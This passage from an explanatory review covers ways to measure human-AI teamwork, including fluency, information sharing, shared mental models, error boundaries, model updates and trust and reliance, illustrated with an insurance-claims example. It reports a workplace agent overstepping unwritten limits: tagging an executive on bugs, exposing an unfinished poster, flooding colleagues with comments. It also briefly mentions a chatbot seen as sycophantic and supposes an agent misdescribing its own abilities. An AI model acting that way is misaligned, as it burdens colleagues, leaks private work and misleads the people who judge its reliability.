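*Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) tested all six measures by showing online workers videos of a person and a robot sharing a workspace. About 50 people rated the videos for each measure. In the clearest result, viewers agreed more strongly that a team worked fluently together when both partners were active for 49% of the time rather than 28%, and both idle for 3% rather than 5%. The person's idle time, which varied from 73% to 86%, made no difference to most ratings. Hoffman's viewers, by contrast, had rated teams as more fluent when the person was idle for longer, perhaps because they saw idle time as a chance to rest. Both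 studies tested the measures against onlookers' impressions, so neither shows that a more fluent team gets better results.

Partners can also get in each other's way. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, defines a conflict as a person's arm entering the robot's workspace while the robot is acting. The yield rate is the share of conflicts in which the robot visibly retreats instead of colliding. Of two AI models trained on the data, the one that synchronised with the person faster and yielded in every conflict also did better on the tasks. With only two models, however, the rankings could easily agree by chance. For a claims agent, a collision might be an edit to a note that the analyst is still writing. The evaluator can count how often the agent makes such edits and how often it waits instead of overwriting the analyst's text.

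### The same agent at two speeds

An agent can be a poor partner just because it acts at the wrong speed. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* reports a 2026 experiment by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez in which people played Overcooked with an agent that followed the same strategy at one of two speeds. The fast version acted on every frame, while the slow version left gaps between actions that matched those of human players. After exclusions, 91 people had played 20 rounds with the fast version and 85 with the slow one. For comparison, the experiment also included 62 pairs of people playing together and the agent playing with itself.

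They scored each kind of mixed team as:

Relative score = mixed team's average / higher of the two averages for human pairs and AI pairs

A value above 1 would mean that mixed teams beat both human pairs and AI pairs. This measure differs from the synergy in the earlier formulas, which compares a team with individuals who work alone. The mixed teams scored 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one. The increase exaggerates the benefit of the slower speed, because slowing the agent also eliminated AI pairs' lead over human pairs and so gave the mixed teams a lower score to match. Even with the slow agent, the mixed teams delivered fewer soups than human pairs did (p = 0.04).

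The record of individual actions showed how the division of work had changed. With the fast agent, people did the larger share of all three jobs: putting onions in the pot, plating the soup and delivering it. The partners specialised when the agent was slow, with the agent adding more of the onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery.

The faster agent contributed less. It had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so it had never played with one as slow as a human. Roessling and colleagues suggest training agents to play at many speeds, which might work better than slowing them down.

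### Information offered before anyone asks

Good partners pass on information before anyone has to request it. Researchers call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling. An evaluator can list the facts that one partner needed from the other, then count how many arrived unasked (O) and how many only after a request (R):

Share offered = O / (O + R)

If an analyst needed 20 facts from the agent and it volunteered 15 of them, the share offered is 75%.

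The best-known experiments on measuring coordination during a task used the crew of a simulated drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports on a project from 2011 to 2016 that studied how people coordinate with a synthetic teammate. The synthetic teammate was the pilot, and it worked with a navigator and a photographer. It ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and exchanged text messages with its crewmates.

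McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of crew. Control crews had three beginners, expert crews had two beginners and an experienced pilot who worked for the researchers, and synthetic crews had two beginners and the computer model. Each session lasted about six and a half hours, according to *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, which analyses the crews' messages.

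According to the summary by Lyons and colleagues, the synthetic crews performed as well as the control crews, and both did worse than the expert crews. But the synthetic crews were slower to process targets and to respond to changes, and they pushed less information. Effective crews in this task push more information than they pull, because members anticipate what the others will need. An evaluator who saw only the performance scores might miss these differences and conclude that the model could take a beginner's place.

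A crew's total message count does not show who volunteered too little information. The synthetic pilot may have done so, or its human crewmates may have stopped volunteering information to a machine, so evaluators should count each member's messages separately. The synthetic pilot also predates today's language models, which converse far more easily, so its weakness may not carry over to them.

The slow response to changes suggests another measure, recovery from unexpected events. Later experiments with drone crews made the automation or the synthetic pilot fail during a mission. An insurer could run a similar test by having a policyholder correct the date of a loss while the analyst and the agent are halfway through the claim. The evaluator would record three times: when the first partner notices the correction, when both are working from the new date, and when they have redone everything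 that relied on the old one. A long gap between the first two times means one partner knew and did not tell the other, while a long gap between the last two means both knew but were slow to update the file.

### Using what the partner provides

Information or help does little good if the partner doesn't use it. In their Overcooked study, Biswas and colleagues directly measure whether partners use what they are given. They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can do it, and its effects, the facts it makes true.

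Suppose one player puts an onion on the counter. The effect is "onion on counter". A few seconds later, the other player picks up the onion, an action whose precondition is "onion on counter". One player's action has made the other's possible, so the pair of actions counts as an interdependence:

effects of player 1's action ⊆ preconditions of player 2's later action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The interdependence is constructive if the onion also ends up in the soup and doesn't go in a loop. Avoiding a loop means that the first player doesn't get the onion back unchanged and the second player had not already held it in that state. Passing the same onion back and forth therefore doesn't count as constructive.

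Biswas and colleagues tested four agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, they paired each agent with a simple program that kept putting onions on the counter for its partner. The agent that scored highest left 76% of these offers unused, and two others used none. When each agent played with a copy of itself, two of the pairs scored 120 points each, but one averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.8.

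The researchers then ran a study with 31 people. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents did not take up between 70% and 98% of the people's offers. In a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, they did not take up about 40%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because any onion on the counter counts as an offer, even one a player put down just to free their hands.

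Across the teams with people, constructive interdependence correlated strongly with the score in the kitchen that requires cooperation (r = 0.81) and only weakly where cooperation was optional (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is largely a result of the kitchen's rules. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup, so a team can't score without passing things. The best teams there earned 100 points with 20 constructive interdependencies, or 120 points with 24 or 25, which is about five points for each one.

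Biswas and colleagues also retrained three agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence. The agents cooperated more, but their scores stayed about the same. The measure is therefore good at detecting an agent that ignores its partner, but it is a poor predictor of how many soups the team will deliver when cooperation is optional.

The same method could work for insurance claims. By entering the date of a loss, the agent lets the analyst check whether the policy was in force that day. But people often use information just by reading it, and the log won't show that unless the software records which entries the analyst relied on.

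### Unprompted actions at work

Unlike the drone crews with a synthetic pilot, which shared too little information, an agent in a real workplace shared too much. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, followed an agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent had its own account, read the team's chats, documents and bug reports, and could act without a request. It produced more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

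Some of the agent's unprompted actions were welcome. When two people were taking over a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that they continue in a side thread. One user called the agent a "lifesaver". Others described actions that broke rules nobody had written down:

- It compared versions of documents, took the differences for mistakes and left a mass of comments. Developers arrived the next day to a pile of notifications and lost part of the morning to them.
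- It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, as if an executive would be the one to fix them.
- When someone asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, it posted a link to the unfinished poster, which the colleague had not wanted anyone to see yet.
- It treated lively discussions as disputes and offered to arrange a meeting. People then had to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them had asked for.

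The agent had technical access to everything it used. The poster, for example, was in the team's folder, but the team understood that files there might not be ready to share. The developers had tried to prevent one kind of leak by keeping private conversations with the agent out of its context for group chats. Some users found that this made the agent less useful, because a good project manager acts on what people say in private without repeating it.

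Interviews can't show how often such things happened. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose some people who had a good opinion of the agent and some who had a bad one. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, but the interviewers had not, and the builders saw only anonymised quotations.

An evaluator can get a rate by logging every unprompted action and whether people used it, ignored it or undid it:

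Useful share = unprompted actions that people used / all unprompted actions

The useful share corrects a weakness in the share offered, which an agent can raise by volunteering everything it knows. Suppose the claims agent volunteered 100 facts, of which the analyst needed 15. Its share offered is still 75%, but its useful share is only 15%. The harm from a bad action matters too, since an ignored emoji wastes a second, while a wrong comment on a shared document may interrupt a whole team.

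Some of the extra work that an agent creates for people will not appear in its log. Some users, for example, moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where the agent could not see them. An evaluator who studied only the agent's channels would find no leaks and would miss the work people did to avoid them.

### What happens between the people

An agent can also change how the people in its group treat each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a paper that Nia Nixon and others at the University of California, Irvine, released in July 2026, compared 16 groups of two students and an AI teammate with 17 groups of three students. Each group had about 18 minutes to decide in a text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes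 the study in detail.

The researchers used software that compares each message with earlier ones. Two of its measures are responsivity, how much a person's messages respond to what teammates have written, and social impact, how much teammates' messages respond to what that person has written. The AI wrote more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups, and its messages contained less new information than the students'.

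The students in these groups also responded less to one another. Their responsivity averaged 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups, and their social impact averaged 0.068, compared with 0.099. They felt influence was less equally shared and reported a weaker sense of belonging, though the difference in belonging was of borderline statistical significance. These effects were present from the start of the conversation and did not grow.

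The more the AI talked, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52), but with only 16 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to almost zero. Students in AI groups also had one human partner, while those in the other groups had two, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the missing student. Group size alone is unlikely to explain all of it, since each student in an AI group contributed less even though there were fewer students to fill the time. A third condition, with two students and no AI, would separate the effect of adding an agent from that of removing a person.

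A later study by the same laboratory suggests that some effects take weeks to appear. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 student teams an AI teammate for weekly sessions and limited it to roughly 30% of the turns. In nine teams, the agent challenged ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions the group had overlooked.

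Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging one throughout. Yet their ratings of how well the team combined ideas and handled disagreements were lower with the supportive agent at first but higher by the end. An evaluator who stopped after one session, or asked only whether the agent was helpful, would have preferred the challenging agent.

The evidence comes from a small number of teams, and the main analysis covers only four sessions. The team rating was the students' own opinion, based on three questions whose answers did not agree closely. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show whether either version was better than having no agent.

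### Which measures predict the result

Successful handovers of information have the best evidence of any communication measure. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviews 51 publications on teams that operate ships remotely and on similar work. It describes research in which the rate at which teammates passed on mission-critical information correlated strongly with their situational awareness and mission success. Those teams worked in high-risk operations, so the link still needs testing in offices.

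Josten does not accept the number of messages alone as evidence that a team is thinking together. A message must contain something relevant to the task, be taken up by a teammate, and change the team's understanding or plans. Message counts may still be related to performance. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams and performed worse. The paper suggests that the lack of communication may have been one reason. But the AI member of those teams talked more than its human partners, as it did in the Irvine groups, so a higher count may only mean that the agent is talkative.

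Brain measurements are also hard to interpret. In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) recorded the brain activity of 42 people who worked in pairs to search a virtual building for victims. Each pair's third teammate was a navigator, either a person or a robot that a researcher secretly controlled. The pair's brain activity was more closely synchronised when the navigator was a robot, although trust in the team was similar. Synchrony can accompany good cooperation, but Spenceley and Mehta note that teammates' brain activity may also synchronise when the same thing distracts them. An evaluator therefore could not tell from higher synchrony whether the robot had helped.

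There is not yet comparable evidence that the fluency measures, or the share of unprompted actions that are useful, predict a team's results. These measures can still help developers find a fault, such as an agent that leaves its partner waiting, but an insurer should not choose between two agents based on idle time alone.

The insurer can test the measures on its own claims, but it should compare sessions on equally difficult claims. Complicated claims produce more questions, more waiting and more wrong decisions, so all three will rise together even if none causes the others. The insurer can use half of the sessions to find which measures correlate with correct decisions, and the other half, with different analysts, to check that the correlations hold.

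## Measuring whether the partners understand each other

A log can show that an analyst sat idle while the agent worked, but not why. She may have thought that finding the policy clause was the agent's job, or she may not have known that the agent could work on the letter at the same time. Psychologists explain such misunderstandings with the theory of shared mental models. A mental model is the organised knowledge a person uses to explain what something does and predict what it will do next. Teammates with compatible models can anticipate each other's actions, which helps most when they have no time to talk.

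### Knowledge of the task and of the team

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that teammates need to share four models. The equipment model covers their tools, and the task model covers procedures, strategies and likely problems. The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and how members communicate. The team model covers what each member knows and is good or bad at. In the claims office, the partners might need to know which files the software can open, that flood claims require a surveyor's report, that the agent drafts and the analyst decides, and that the agent misreads handwriting.

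Mathieu and colleagues reduced the four kinds of mental model to two, knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), 56 pairs of students flew combat missions in a computer simulation. Pairs with more similar models of either kind worked together better, and better teamwork was linked to better performance. Similarity had no significant direct link with performance.

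The partners' models can differ. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that partners may know different things and even disagree, so long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. For example, an analyst needs to know which old claims the agent can search, but not how it searches them.

Teammates' mental models can also be similar but wrong. As Mathieu and colleagues write, "Similarity does not equal quality". Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured the similarity and accuracy of mental models in 71 combat teams of the Singapore army, using the ratings of three experienced captains as the standard for accuracy. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six military tasks. For the soldiers' models of the task, similarity correlated with the team's score at 0.29 and accuracy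 at 0.42. For their knowledge of the team, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23, respectively. The link between accuracy and performance is less settled than the link for similarity, because only one of three earlier studies had found it.

### Four ways to measure understanding

The standard method is to have people rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. Lim and Klein gave each soldier 14 statements about the task, such as "The team is highly effective", and asked the soldier to rate all 91 possible pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). They did the same with 14 statements about teamwork.

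An evaluator can compare two people's ratings by correlating them, but a correlation captures only the pattern. If one partner rates three pairs 4, 2 and 0, and the other rates them 1, −1 and −3, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they are three points apart on every pair. For this reason, Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, also calculated the distance between the ratings:

Distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

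Here a and b are the two partners' ratings of the same pair. In the example the distance is √27, or about 5.2, and identical ratings would give zero. Bedwell's results for 60 student teams depended on which of the two measures she used, so an evaluator should report both.

A second method, network similarity, converts the ratings into a diagram. A program called Pathfinder links the concepts that a person considers closely related, and the evaluator counts the links two people have in common:

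Network similarity = links in both networks / links in at least one network

If an analyst's network and a colleague's each have six links and share four, the two networks contain eight different links, so their similarity is 4/8, or 0.5. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study averaged only 0.20 after ten weeks of training together.

Questionnaires are much quicker. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) presents one with 20 statements that suits any kind of team and takes a few minutes. But it measures only whether people believe they share an understanding. Two partners may both be sure they agree on what "urgent" means, while one has in mind an hour and the other a day.

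*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of human teams to compare methods of measuring shared mental models. Similarity in paired ratings correlated at 0.27 with how well teams worked together, and similarity in questionnaire answers at −0.05. Shared models were related to team performance whichever method researchers used. The questionnaire result comes from only five studies whose results varied widely, so it is a reason to prefer ratings but not proof that questionnaires are useless.

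The fourth method is to have each partner predict what the other will do. The evaluator shows an analyst a claim, hides the agent's decision and asks whether the agent will get it right. The overall share of correct predictions can be misleading. Agent A, for example, made 32 errors on 200 claims. An analyst who always predicts success is right 168 times but foresees none of the errors. Another analyst predicts an error on 40 claims and is right about 20 of them. She is also right 168 times (20 errors and 148 successes), but she foresees 20 of the 32 errors. The evaluator should therefore report separately how many errors the analyst foresaw and how many false alarms she raised.

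### Two partners who agree and are wrong

In this invented example, an analyst and an agent rate how strongly five features of a claim are related to the agent being right. The scale runs from −4 (the agent is usually wrong when the feature is present) to 4 (it is usually right), with 0 for no relation. The last column has the correct ratings, based on a check of the agent's past decisions.

| Feature of the claim | Analyst | Agent | Correct rating |
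|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports high confidence | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| The claim resembles earlier ones | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| The policy changed recently | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| The documents are handwritten | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| The file is long | −3 | −3 | 1 |

The partners' ratings correlate at 0.99 with a distance of only 2.0, so by either measure they share a model. But the analyst's ratings correlate with the correct ones at −0.36, with a distance of 8.1, and the agent's at −0.41, with a distance of 9.3. This analyst would double-check long files that the agent handles well and approve, without checking, claims under recently changed policies, where the agent does worst.

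This could easily happen if the analyst learned about the agent by asking it. An agent that describes its abilities persuasively but wrongly makes the two models more similar but the analyst's model less accurate. So the correct ratings have to come from the agent's record, not from its own description.

### Learning where the agent errs

For a person who has to accept or overrule an agent's answers, the most useful part of the team model is knowing when the agent is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. To study how people learn this boundary, they had online workers play a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI system called Marvin.

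The workers could not judge the objects themselves. In each round they either accepted Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or pressed a "compute" button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. They then found out the result. To do well, they had to discover which objects Marvin got wrong.

Most people improved with practice, but not steadily. In one game, Marvin failed on all small circles. One worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to overrule it on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. After that, the worker acted as if Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

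Some error boundaries were easier to learn than others, even when Marvin was equally accurate. Teams scored higher when one rule described the errors (such as red squares) than when describing them took two rules (red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell when the objects had more features. Workers also learned well when Marvin's errors all fell within one group of objects, even if Marvin was sometimes right about that group. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of that group and 15% of everything else, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

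The payoffs may explain part of that last result, since workers had little to gain from learning when to trust Marvin. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Outside the group of frequent errors, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answers earned an average of only 1 cent a round, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there.

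Real work is also harder because feedback is slower. Marvin's players got feedback within seconds, whereas an insurer may not learn for months, if ever, that it wrongly refused a claim. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn. To find out how long analysts need to learn an agent's weaknesses, an evaluator should repeat the prediction test after, for example, 20, 100 and 500 claims, with feedback as slow as in the office.

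### When an update helps the agent and hurts the team

A person who has learned an agent's error boundary has to learn it again if the boundary moves. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same research group replaced the AI system with a more accurate version partway through the game. The team improved when the new version kept the old one's successes, but did worse when it made errors where the old one had been reliable, even though the new version was more accurate overall. Scores dropped and then settled again as people adjusted.

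The researchers measure how well a new version preserves the old one's successes as:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the insurer's agent gets 168 of 200 claims right, and its analysts have learned to accept those answers and decide the other 32 claims themselves. An update fixes 22 of the agent's old errors but introduces 14 new ones, raising its score to 176. Compatibility is 154/168, or about 92%. Analysts who keep their old habits still decide the 22 corrected claims themselves, so they don't benefit from the corrections. They also accept the 14 new errors, so the team gets 14 more claims wrong than before the update.

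New errors of this kind are not unusual. When the researchers retrained models on more data, accuracy rose but compatibility was sometimes surprisingly low. They also showed that developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility by penalising new errors during retraining.

For evaluators, it follows that a team result applies only to the version of the agent in the trial. After every change of model, the insurer should retest:

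1. Run the old and new versions on the same claims, calculate the compatibility and sort the new errors by type. A language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so run the old version twice as well. If it repeats only 93% of its own correct answers, a compatibility of 92% is no cause for alarm.
2. Give analysts who know the old version a prediction test that includes the new types of error.
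3. Repeat the team trial with some of those experienced analysts. Newcomers have no old habits to unlearn, so a trial with newcomers alone would miss the problem.

If the analysts fail the second step, the insurer can show them examples of the new errors before the update goes live, and test them again.

### What the agent knows about the person

An agent also needs to understand its partner well enough to predict their reactions. If it expects an analyst to reject a draft, it can ask a question first or mark the doubtful passage. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI models can make such predictions.

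They recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, among them architects, lawyers and music producers, who brought problems from their own jobs and worked on them with an agent, usually Claude. The 100 sessions came to 115 hours of screen recordings. Annotators then labelled what people did with 692 pieces of the agents' work:

- Adopt (66%): the person used the output as it was.
- Modify (19%): the person changed it before using it.
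- Reject (15%): the person reviewed it and did not use it.

Much of this happened where the agent could not see it. One architect received a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt it in separate design software, keeping the zoning but correcting the lobby and storage areas. The chat log would have shown only that Claude delivered a plan. The shares also varied by profession, with lawyers modifying 41% of outputs, about twice the rate in any other field.

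In the forecasting test, a model watched the recording from the person's request to the delivery of the output and predicted one of the three responses. In an easier version, the recording also included the response. Hayati and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which for each label combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that label that were right) with recall (the share of the true cases that it found):

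F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They averaged F1 over the three labels, so rejections counted as much as the more common adoptions. A program that always predicts adoption gets 0.79 for that label and zero for the other two, an average of 0.26.

Participants also rated their satisfaction with the collaboration from 1 to 5 at each step, and the models predicted these ratings from the recordings. The last column gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual ratings.

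| Model | Forecasting the response (F1) | Recognising it afterwards (F1) | Satisfaction (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict adoption | 0.26 | 0.26 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

GPT-6 Astra was scored on about half of the cases or fewer because of cost. All three models beat the simple program, but they were poor at the forecasts that would help a partner most. Claude's F1 for rejections was 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that people would adopt 71% of the outputs they went on to reject. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not consistently help.

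The models also overestimated people's satisfaction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average guess was 4.83 for steps that people rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they rated 5. No model had a smaller average error than a program that always guessed 5. An agent that judged its own success this way would seldom notice when its partner was unhappy.

Some responses may be impossible to forecast. One participant abandoned a video clip because the sound was unusable and they had run out of credits to generate another. An evaluator who adapts this test should also have an experienced colleague make the same forecasts, since an F1 of 0.5 is close to human performance if people reach 0.55 but far below it if they reach 0.9. The models were watching recordings of other people's sessions. An agent that has worked with the same analyst for months might do better, and the insurer can check this by having it record a forecast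 with every draft.

### Does understanding lie in heads or in interaction?

Nancy Cooke, one of the researchers behind the synthetic pilot experiments, argues that a team's thinking takes place in the interaction between its members, and objects to the idea that its understanding consists of matching knowledge in their heads. In *Theoretical Underpinning of Interactive Team Cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues define team cognition as the cognitive activity of teams, such as planning, deciding and assessing a situation together. On this view, which *Team Cognition as Interaction* also sets out, researchers have to measure team cognition at the level of the team. Averaging what a surgeon and a nurse each wrote on a form would miss how they work out together that a patient is in trouble.

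Timing strengthens the objection, because ratings collected on Monday may be out of date by Wednesday. Lindley and colleagues, who studied two research teams and their own work with agents, describe a cycle in which partners build an understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. Agents add to the problem because they rely on stored plans and notes, which can stay the same while their importance changes. A claims agent may keep following a note to "prioritise storm damage" weeks after the storm claims have been settled.

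The evidence is consistent with both views. Ratings of individual knowledge predict how teams perform, which suggests that this knowledge matters. But in the flight simulation, similar mental models helped only through their effect on how the pairs worked together, as Cooke's theory would predict. An evaluator can measure knowledge before the task and interaction during it, and see which better predicts the result.

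It is also unclear whether agents have mental models at all. A language model will fill in a rating form if asked, but its answers may change with the wording and may have little to do with how it acts. Lindley and colleagues avoid this question by distinguishing between people's mental models, machines' stored representations, and the compatibility of the partners' actions, which anyone can observe.

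Prediction tests don't require an answer either, because they measure behaviour. An evaluator can count how often the analyst foresees the agent's errors and how often the agent foresees the analyst's corrections. The tests also partly meet Cooke's objection if the evaluator interrupts a sample of claims halfway through and asks each partner what the other will do next.

Success on such a test does not prove mutual understanding, because an agent might predict rejections from the time of day without understanding the reasons for them. In *Understanding Is a Process*, Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue that no single test can show that one partner understands another, and recommend a series of tests that probe where understanding breaks down. The evaluator can change one detail at a time, such as the analyst's deadline or the wording of the policy, and check whether the predictions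 change when the behaviour does.

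## Measuring trust and reliance

An evaluator has to measure both what people think of an agent and what they do with its output, because the two can differ. An analyst may know that the agent often misreads handwriting and still approve its summary of a handwritten file because she has 30 more claims to finish that day. A colleague who trusts the agent completely may check every line because the office rules require it.

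### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The usual definition of trust as an attitude comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The full definition requires that the person be vulnerable, so trust matters only when the person has something to lose.

Earlier researchers defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See arrange these in a sequence. An analyst's beliefs about the agent, such as that it got last week's claims right, shape her attitude towards it, which is trust. Because of that attitude, she intends to accept its next recommendation, and she may then do so, which is reliance.

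Whether people rely on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An analyst may overrule an agent she trusts because she is sure of her own judgement, or accept advice from one she doubts because she is overworked.

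Lee and See describe two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance does not justify doing so. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

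One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead an analyst to pay a claim because the agent recommended it, or to overlook an exclusion in the policy because the agent did not flag it. But an analyst who accepts bad advice isn't necessarily biased, since she may have lacked the time or knowledge to check it.

Trust is appropriate when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See break this match down into calibration, resolution and specificity:

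- Calibration is whether the level of trust is right. Agent A decides 84% of claims correctly, so an analyst who expects 95% trusts it too much and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when the agent's ability changes. If an agent is right on 95% of typed files and 60% of handwritten ones, an analyst who expects 85% and 80% has poor resolution.
- Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An analyst might trust the agent to extract dates but not to judge whether a story is plausible, and might trust it less in the week after an update.

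A single question about overall trust can reveal poor calibration at best. To measure the other two, the evaluator has to ask more than once, about different kinds of claims and different functions.

### What trust questionnaires ask

One of the best-known trust questionnaires, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is reliable", from 1 to 7. The five statements that express distrust come first, which may influence the answers to the other seven. Other questionnaires measure a person's general inclination to trust machines, which helps to explain why two people rate the same agent differently.

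In their Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues used statements written for teammates, such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "I understand the bot's intentions". After playing with a second agent, people also said which of the two they trusted more. A direct comparison avoids the problem that one person's 5 may be another's 6. Siu and colleagues calculated an overall teamwork rating by adding the answer about trust to five others, including one about predictability. This total is convenient, but a change in it could come from any of the six answers.

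Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, point out that questionnaires interrupt the work and often come only after a trial of several minutes. An analyst who lost trust in the agent after one strange recommendation and regained it two claims later might give the same answer at the end as one whose trust never changed.

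The answers also predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they would rely on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in following advice.

Trust may rise without any visible effect on decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

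### Tracking trust while people work

Rindfuss and colleagues tried to follow trust from moment to moment. Twelve people monitored a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and participants could open the underlying images to check it. They reported their trust on a slider while sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, and skin and brain activity, and the software recorded their clicks.

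A statistical model used these signals and some background information about each person to predict the slider ratings in trials that were not used to train it, and it accounted for about 64% of their variation. Rindfuss and colleagues did not test it on new people, so it may depend on the habits of these twelve. Most employers could record clicks, though few would ask staff to wear a cap of electrodes.

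Some researchers treat clicks as a direct measure of trust. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people guide simulated aircraft past enemy fire with advice from an agent. They counted an accepted recommendation as trust and a rejected or ignored one as no trust. People accepted more advice from agents with a human-like avatar and a lower military rank, although every agent had the same error rates.

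In Lee and See's terms, the experiment measured reliance. Each mission lasted at most 40 seconds and involved up to eight aircraft, so a participant might have ignored a recommendation simply because they were busy. The result still suggests that an avatar can change how much people rely on an agent, even when the agent's advice is no better.

An insurer could record, for every 20 claims, how often each analyst accepts the agent's recommendation and how often she opens the scanned documents first. If she checks the documents less over time but accepts as many recommendations, she may trust the agent more or have more work, so the insurer should also record how many claims are waiting. When an analyst notices an error by the agent, the insurer can count how many claims she handles before she returns to her earlier habits. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*,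 reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

### The two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's answer when it is right and keeping one's own when the agent is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed measuring this with two rates. For both, a person answers alone, sees the agent's answer, and then gives a final answer.

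Adoption rate = wrong first answers that the person changed to the agent's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the agent right

Resistance rate = right first answers that the person kept / all cases in which the person was first right and the agent wrong

Researchers usually call the first measure relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the second relative self-reliance (RSR). Both leave out cases in which the person and the agent agree from the start, because these do not clearly show reliance on the agent (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

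The table sorts the insurer's 200 claims in this way. With either agent, the analysts' first answers were right on 140 claims, the same number as when they worked alone.

| Analyst's first answer | Agent's answer | Final answer | Claims with agent A | Claims with agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 122 | 116 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 42 | 36 |
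| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 14 | 18 |

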